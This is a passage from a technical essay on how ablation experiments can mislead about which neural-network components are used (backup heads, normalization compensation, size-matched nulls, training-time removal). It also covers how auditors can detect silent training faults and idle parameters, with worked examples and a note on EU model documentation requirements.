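Some of the repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller number S′ and everything that remains gets larger:

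change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though every other component's output is unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider their measure only approximate. Zero ablation can exaggerate this compensation. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, zeroing a helpful output sometimes raised the correct token's score.

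They also traced some of the repair to small groups of neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x.

Backup heads can hide even more of a part's role. In GPT-2 small, three "name-mover" heads help write the right name in sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three lowered the margin between the right and wrong names' scores by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads made up for much of the loss, as their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name-movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage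 as the sum of their individual effects.

### Finding a dormant backup

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, removes each candidate twice. For a candidate u and a set S of main components that the researcher chooses in advance,

score of u = (size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S present)

The size of an effect is the average squared change in the model's token scores, weighted by the original probabilities and ignoring any shift that all the token scores share. An irrelevant head has almost no effect in either condition, so the head's score is close to zero. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero, while a backup head scores high.

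When S was the three name-movers, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues then removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name-movers for depth and for how much damage their removal caused. The method's score fell from 94% to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so its ranking depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage.

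They also prove that measurements on the intact model can't always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof uses a small example, which in simplified form is

output = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 while the main components work and 0 once they are removed. The backup's output, b, is 1. A second component, n, also outputs 1, but nothing uses that output.

While q is 1, the formula multiplies b by zero, so removing b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Removing n also changes nothing, and its gradient is also 0. The two components have the same activation too, so any score based on activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must be the same for both. Once q is 0, removing b eliminates the entire output, while removing n still changes nothing.

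The proof doesn't rule out methods based on reading the weights. In this example, the weights would reveal that b has a route to the output and n has none. The proof also applies only when the backup is perfectly dormant. GPT-2's backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the margin, which may be why methods that used only the intact model did better than chance.

In practice, it is hard to know which components to remove first, because GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads. The evidence from other tasks is also weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a direct measure of how much repair each head did. The two rankings agreed more often than not in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

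### Was the compensation already there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that a "backup" component already opposes an earlier component in the intact model. In their account, ablating the earlier component only releases that opposition and does not switch the backup on, despite what the name suggests.

They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the model's true-or-false verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the activation of these core neurons in steps. For a true statement, they describe an imposed activation v by its dose:

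λ = 2(m − v) / (a_false − a_true)

where a_true and a_false are the neuron's normal activations on the two statements and m is the midpoint between them. The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron favors neither answer, and −1 when it gives the signal for the opposite answer.

An ordinary ablation, which sets the neuron to zero, can do much more than remove a signal, and its strength on this scale can vary arbitrarily from one pair of statements to the next. If the two activations are 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which is twice the opposite signal. If they are 4.5 and 3.5, the dose is −8.

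At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict. A component that waited for the core to fail would have a flat response followed by a jump. They found roughly straight lines instead:

contribution = own + γλ

Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. Of 81 later components (neurons and other single directions in the weights), 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so their support for the verdict grew as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach showed the same linear relationship, and all seven were counterweights.

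Gong and colleagues' two figures for the backup heads fit such a line. If the heads' combined contribution is 1.68 without the name-movers' signal and 0.57 with it, then own is 1.68 and γ is −1.11. A sudden switch would fit two points equally well, and the two papers measure contributions differently. But when Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers progressively, the backups' response grew with each removal, which favors a gradual response over a switch.

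Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight-line law on only one kind of question, at a single answer position, and mostly on components whose weights pointed to words about truth or falsehood. The lines also flatten beyond a dose of −1. Even if the law holds more widely, some components could still be dormant backups. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes nothing at a dose of 1, so removing it from the intact model would not affect the verdict.

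### Damage that any disturbance would cause

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Replacing its output disturbs the residual stream, and some points in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance of that size.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, propose a control for this. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which read an image as a sequence and carry a running summary along it. Mean ablation of a block with output x adds the change

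d = (average output) − x

to the residual stream. The control leaves x in place and adds d with its entries shuffled. If d is (3, 0, −4), for instance, the control might add (−4, 3, 0). Both have length 5 and enter at the same point, but the shuffled version no longer lines up with what the block computed. Kousar and Zia call this a size-matched null. The difference in accuracy between the two runs is the content effect, and it is positive if the real ablation does more harm.

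On 50,000 images, removing a single block from the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. Shuffling the block's changes instead lowered it by almost as much. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect had a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points. For the block with the largest loss, removal lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and shuffling lowered it by 1.29. That block would usually be ranked as the most important, but its rank reflects a sensitive position more than anything it computed.

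The control can detect content when it is present. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablations do up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones, and in Swin-T up to 1.0 point more. MambaVision's blocks have small content effects partly because removing any one of them does little damage. Relative to the damage from removing a block in each model, the content effect in the smallest MambaVision model was about as large as in Swin-T, though much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

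Removing blocks in groups gave a very different result. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, for the smallest model.

| Blocks | Sum of single removals | All removed together | Shuffled changes to all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

Across three model sizes, removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. For the shuffled changes, the ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5, even when Kousar and Zia shuffled neighboring blocks in the same way so that their disturbances still reinforced each other. So the attention blocks compute something the model needs, but any one of them can be removed without much damage as long as the others remain. The evidence was weaker for pairs of neighboring blocks, because shuffled changes reproduced most of the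 extra damage in three of the four pairs tested.

The control matches the size and place of a disturbance but not its direction, so a content effect could arise partly because later layers are unusually sensitive to certain directions. The study also covers only one family of hybrid models. Within each stage, all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger loss for attention comes from the type of block or its position.

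Experiments on language models need a similar control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing this set hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing the set identified for a different task hurt performance about as much. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing components and 5.4 with another. The sets overlapped heavily, mainly because they shared feed-forward blocks that seem useful for almost everything. Sets of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

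In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed a handful of heads that they had linked to mathematical reasoning in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%. When they instead zeroed heads linked to trivia questions, the score fell to 0%. The trivia heads may supply something the model needs for any coherent answer, so this result doesn't show that they do the mathematics. In a 7-billion-weight model, zeroing the corresponding trivia heads raised the score from 40% to 50%.

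### Removed after training, or never there

All of these tests leave the other weights as they are. They measure how much a finished network relies on a component, which can differ greatly from how much a network would lose by training without it. The second quantity is

(final loss when trained without the component) − (final loss when trained with it)

Fine-tuning a model after deleting layers falls between the two, because the remaining weights can adapt but start from the values they learned before the deletion.

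Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured both quantities for part of an activation function. In many current language models, the feed-forward block multiplies two sets of numbers, one of which first goes through a gate. The common SwiGLU design uses the gate

g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g)

For large positive g, the gate's output is close to g itself, so it keeps growing. This is its open positive tail. Ge and colleagues built an alternative, MemGLU, with the gate

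k × tanh(g) / cosh(g)

where k is a constant that makes the typical output about as large as SwiGLU's at the start of training. This gate peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back toward zero.

They first trained ordinary SwiGLU models with 9 million and 30 million weights and changed the gate only during evaluation. In the larger model, about 5% of gate inputs were above 0.88, but these accounted for about half of the sum of squared gate outputs. Setting the gate to zero for all inputs above 0.88 raised the loss by 0.403 nats in the smaller model and 0.960 in the larger one, so by this test the gate's outputs for those inputs are essential.

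Part of that damage comes from the replacement value. Just below the cutoff, SwiGLU's gate outputs about 0.62, so hard removal makes the output drop abruptly to 0. When Ge and colleagues instead held the output at 0.62 for all larger inputs, the loss rose by only 0.032 and 0.122 nats. The models still depended on the tail, but far less than hard removal suggested.

The models trained with MemGLU from the start ended with nearly the same loss as the SwiGLU models.

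| Model size | SwiGLU loss (nats) | MemGLU loss (nats) | Rise when the tail is set to zero after training (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 5.727 | 5.720 | 0.403 |
| 30 million | 3.554 | 3.558 | 0.960 |

MemGLU models still received inputs above 0.88 (about 4% of all inputs in the larger model), but these supplied only about 8% of the gate outputs' total squared size. Ge and colleagues infer that each network adapted to its own gate during training. The finished SwiGLU networks use the tail heavily, but a network of this size can reach that loss without one.

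It is unclear whether this holds for larger models. Ge and colleagues trained three matched pairs at each size. MemGLU had the lower loss in all three pairs at 9 million weights and the higher loss in all three at 30 million, so its effect on loss may worsen as models grow.

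## What can an auditor of a training run conclude?

Which tests an auditor can run depends on what the developer provides. Some developers share only a loss curve. Others also provide logs for each component, saved checkpoints with data to run them on, or enough computing power to train comparison models. Each addition lets the auditor make stronger claims about which parts of the model are used.

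### With only the loss curve

An auditor can conclude from a loss curve alone that the network as a whole got better at predicting its training data. If the text's bigram entropy is known and a transformer's loss is below it, some attention heads must also be working. The auditor can't tell for certain from the curve whether any particular layer, head or neuron is used, or whether the training code worked as intended.

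*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors, which don't stop a run but lead to a worse or incorrect model. About a third came from users' code, another third from training frameworks, and most of the rest from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training setups. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems with five open models (gpt-oss-20b and recent models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families). Thirty-two were silent, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that had passed the system's tests for stable training.

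Most silent errors don't leave a part idle. The table separates faults that leave a component idle, because its weights don't learn, from faults that corrupt training, because working parts learn or compute the wrong thing.

| Fault | Kind | Loss during training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a model adapted from an earlier one, only the batch-normalization weights could train | Idles | Kept changing | Jiang and colleagues |
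| Rounding erased the updates to 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed | Idles | Looked normal | Wen and colleagues |
| Copies of BLOOM-176B's normalization weights drifted apart on different GPUs | Corrupts | Looked healthy | Jiang and colleagues |
| A conversion program swapped the rows and columns of expert matrices in gpt-oss-20b | Corrupts | Started far too high, then fell | Wen and colleagues |
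| Some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient | Corrupts | Fell | Wen and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3-Flash got no training on the token that ends a reply | Corrupts | Fell | Wen and colleagues |

Even the faults in the table that left parts of the network idle did not make those parts useless. In the first case, the signal still passed through all the frozen layers, as it did in Norton's game-playing agents.

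Hugging Face and its partners trained the language model BLOOM-176B in 2022 on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The training program split most layers across GPUs but kept a full copy of each small normalization layer on several of them. Because of a bug, the program applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, to only one of the copies. The copies received different updates and drifted apart, and the developers didn't notice for ten days.

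The training loss was accurate for the model as it existed across the GPUs, but saving that model as a single file required merging the copies. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging raised the validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

In the gpt-oss-20b case, the loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. A model that spread its probability evenly across its vocabulary would need 26 million tokens in that vocabulary to have a loss that high. Anyone who knew the correct starting value would have seen the problem at the first step. But the convergence test required only stable training, and the loss did fall.

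Other collections also consist mostly of corrupting faults. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs in two widely used training libraries and found three new ones, including calculations with outdated or wrongly scaled inputs. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs at ByteDance that passed general stress tests but computed wrong results on particular training data. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for testing models before training, finds that 15 of the 18 errors in Jiang and colleagues' public collection lie outside the model, such as in the training loop or the communication between GPUs. So an auditor who finds every layer working has not ruled out most of the known silent errors.

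Parts can also go idle without any bug. The neurons that Muon starves die under an optimizer that is working as designed.

### Why a correctly predicted loss is weak evidence

Developers often predict a large model's loss from smaller runs and take a match as a sign that the large run is healthy. The value of a match depends on whether the smaller runs could have had the same defect. By Bayes' rule,

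odds of a defect after the match = odds before × (chance of the match with the defect) / (chance without it)

Suppose that a defect appears only in the large run and costs 0.022 nats, the earlier estimate for a 70-billion-weight model with half its weights dead. Suppose also that prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0174 nats, the typical error that Ajroldi and colleagues found with the Chinchilla formula. If the loss is exactly as predicted, the ratio is

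e^(−0.022² / (2 × 0.0174²)) ≈ 0.45

The match therefore roughly halves the odds of the defect. If only a tenth of the weights are dead, the loss rises by about 0.003 nats and the ratio is 0.99, so the match barely changes the odds. If every smaller run had the same defect, the prediction already includes its effect on the loss, so the ratio is 1 and the match is no evidence against the defect.

Training runs that use Muon can easily share an inefficiency that raises their loss. Muon has to approximate a matrix calculation at each training step, and *Aurora* compares several ways of doing so in a model with 340 million weights. The validation loss was 2.607 with a common five-step approximation and 2.577 with a nearly exact calculation. If every run in a series used the five-step version and its loss rose by a similar amount, the predicted loss would include that increase, and the next run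 would match the prediction. The prediction would also include the increase in loss caused by neurons that die under Muon.

Wen and colleagues also note that when a framework first supports a new model, comparing runs can miss a fault in the new code because all of the model's runs share it. They therefore use references from outside the code under test, such as the model's official release.

Comparing a run's loss with another run's is much more informative if the other run can't have the same fault. After a restart, the optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

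### With logs for each component

An auditor can conclude from component logs that a part received gradient and changed during a stated period, or that it received almost none and hardly changed. The period matters because a useful part can have small gradients or updates for a while. *Aurora* counts a component as dead only if its gradients and updates both stay small throughout training, so an auditor needs logs from the whole run to apply that definition.

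Reading such logs by hand is slow, and Jiang and colleagues built a program, TrainCheck, that checks some of them automatically. It relies on training invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout a run, and finds them as follows:

1. It runs reliable example programs and records their function calls and the state of the model.
2. It fills in general templates from these records, such as "these two sets of weights stay equal" or "this call changes the weights".
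3. It looks for conditions that separate the cases where a rule held from those where it failed, and discards the rule if it finds none.
4. It checks the remaining rules during the actual training run.

For BLOOM-176B, the relevant rule is that copies of the same weights on different GPUs must be equal, unless the program has split those weights between GPUs. A run on two GPUs was enough to find this rule. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug, TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third training step, right after clipping first took effect.

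TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors, each within one step of its trigger. Detectors that looked for spikes, stalls and anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient norms caught only two. In both cases the model had stopped learning entirely and the loss stayed constant.

One of the rules tests directly for idle weights by checking that each optimizer step changes the model's parameters. It helped diagnose a bug in which the optimizer held the wrong parameters and updated none of those the model was using.

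However, TrainCheck records only a hash of each set of weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any number in the set changes. If rounding erased 92% of the updates in a matrix, the other 8% would still change the hash, so the rule would hold. Plumbline can catch this kind of fault because it recalculates the optimizer's updates in higher precision.

Plumbline also compares gradients with those from a separate implementation of the model. For each group of weights, it computes

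s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient from the training code and g_ref is the reference. If a fault cuts off the gradient to a whole group, g is zero and s is 1. If every gradient in the group is eight times too large, s is 7. The check fails if s is more than four times the normal numerical noise. In a review of these checks, runs without a known defect reached up to 3.44 times the noise, and the failures with a known defect started at 4.35, so the gap between them was narrow.

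These checks test whether the code is correct, so they would not detect a neuron that died under correct code. Its gradient would be close to zero in both implementations. Logs of gradients and updates also do not show whether a part affects the output.

### With checkpoints and data

With a saved checkpoint and suitable data, an auditor can remove a component and measure the loss. If the loss rises, this supports the claim that the component is functionally used in that checkpoint, on those inputs, by at least a stated amount.

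The auditor should first check that the checkpoint contains the model that was trained. Wen and colleagues found that two frameworks left a whole lookup table out of the files they exported for one Qwen model. TrainCheck helped diagnose a bug in DeepSpeed, another training library, that produced incomplete checkpoints if the user froze some weights too early. Running the checkpoint on a recent batch and comparing its loss with the logged value can quickly reveal large discrepancies.

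Suppose an auditor has to determine whether every layer of a 32-layer language model is functionally used. There are 32 ways to remove one layer, 496 ways to remove two, and about 4.3 billion subsets in all (2^32). At one minute per test, the single removals would take about half an hour and the pairs about eight hours. Testing every subset would take more than 8,000 years.

Before looking at any results, the auditor fixes three things:

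- **Inputs:** 10,000 documents drawn at random from the training data, with a separate set for fitting replacement values.
- **Threshold:** a rise of 0.01 nats per token, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%.
- **Method:** optimal ablation, which puts the least damaging constant in place of a layer's output.

It is worth removing each of the 32 layers alone and also each of the 496 pairs, because later layers can partly make up for a single missing one. Suppose that removing any one of 27 layers raises the loss by at least 0.013 nats. The table gives invented results for the other five.

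| Layers removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 22 | 0.006 |
| 23 | 0.007 |
| 22 and 23 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.004 |
| 27 | 0.003 |
| 20 and 27 | 0.019 |
| 25 | 0.001 |

Layers 22 and 23 each look idle when tested alone, but removing both raises the loss about three times as much as the two single removals combined. With layer 23 already gone, removing layer 22 raises the loss by another 0.034 nats. Layers 20 and 27 also compensate for each other, though less strongly. Without the pair tests, the auditor would have wrongly reported five layers as possibly idle instead of one.

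Suppose that removing layer 25 adds at most 0.002 nats to the loss when any one other layer is already missing. The auditor can then test layer 25 further by removing it along with each pair of other layers, which takes 465 more runs, or about eight hours. Suppose this raises the loss by at most 0.003 nats more than removing the pair alone. The tests that remove the first layer are less informative, because the rest of the model may hardly work without it.

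These differences are larger than the sampling error. Each test uses the same documents with and without the layer, so variation between training seeds doesn't matter. If the change in loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the standard error over 10,000 documents is 0.05/√10,000 = 0.0005 nats. To cover all 993 of the auditor's tests at once with 95% confidence, the margin must be about 3.9 standard errors, or about 0.002 nats. Layer 25 stays below the threshold with that margin added, and the 27 layers stay above it with the margin subtracted.

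An average can still hide a rare use. A rise of 0.001 nats could come from a rise of 0.1 nats on one document in a hundred. The auditor should therefore look at the documents on which removing layer 25 did the most harm, and repeat the test on new documents of the same kinds. If the harm doesn't recur, the auditor could sign this finding:

We tested the final checkpoint on 10,000 random documents from its training data. We replaced each layer's output with the best constant, fitted on separate documents, and counted the layer as used if this raised the average loss by more than 0.01 nats per token. By this test, 27 of the 32 layers are used. Layers 20, 22, 23 and 27 met the threshold only when one other layer was also replaced. Layer 25 did not meet it alone or with any one or two other layers replaced. We did not test it with three or more others replaced, and we do not conclude that it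 is dead or that a model trained without it would perform as well.

The auditor can't conclude that layer 25 is dead, because the auditor tested a limited sample of text and has no record of the layer's gradients. A type of document that makes up fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the training documents could be missing from the sample, by the 3/n bound. Layer 25 could also be a backup that matters only when three or more other layers are missing.

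An auditor who understood exactly how the model worked would not have to choose among subsets, but that understanding is far out of reach. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, has been trying to understand completely. The largest one that its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into another with 432 weights but did not fully understand it.

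In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team no longer makes this its main goal and now gives more priority to research that could help with safety work immediately or within about 18 months, partly because safety work increasingly needs interpretability.

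### With the means to train comparison models

To find out whether the developer needed to include layer 25, the auditor would have to train models with 31 and 32 layers under otherwise identical conditions, because removing the layer from the finished model doesn't show this. Comparing the two models' final losses could support the claim that, with a given recipe and model size, leaving out the layer changes the final loss by less than a stated amount.

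The models come from different training runs, so seed variation matters here. Suppose the auditor wants a difference of 0.01 nats to be at least three standard errors. If the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, as in the least noisy of the earlier experiments, the auditor needs two runs of each design. If the standard deviation is 0.008 nats, the auditor needs twelve of each.

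For a large model, even two extra runs may cost too much. Smaller models are cheaper, but the result may not hold for the large one, as the reversal between Ge and colleagues' two model sizes suggests.

Comparison models can also help an auditor find shared defects, if the auditor changes the suspected part of the recipe. A different optimizer or independently written code could produce a lower loss and reveal that a defect had raised the loss in all the earlier runs. But an equal loss wouldn't mean that every part of the original model was working, as Cetin and colleagues' experiment with dead neurons showed.

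*torchtest2* includes a useful test that takes very little compute. It trains a model on a single batch, which a working model should be able to fit closely. A model in which only the batch-normalization weights could train failed to reach the target, while the corrected version reached it. The test can reveal that too little of a model is learning, but a network with one idle layer might still pass easily.

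### What does official documentation ask for?

The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose AI models to document them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) offers a voluntary way to comply, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep the documentation up to date and store it for at least ten years. Free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt.

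The code's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the total number of parameters and the amount of training computation, each to at least two significant figures in the version for the EU's AI Office. It also has fields for training time, energy use, information about the data, and descriptions of the architecture (about 20 words) and the training process (about 400 words). It has no field for a loss curve, component logs, ablation results or any other evidence that the model uses its parameters.

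The closest field in the form is the one on the training process, where developers are asked to explain "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable". The form has no definition of this phrase. Its sample answer covers the starting weights, the optimizer, the training objective and later training on human preferences, but not which parts of the model matter. A developer could add test results there but doesn't have to.

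An auditor could not detect idle parts from the figures that the form does require. A dead weight still counts toward the parameter count, and in ordinary training the computer still does the calculations that involve it. A 70-billion-weight model with half its weights dead could therefore have the same reported size and training computation as one that used them all.
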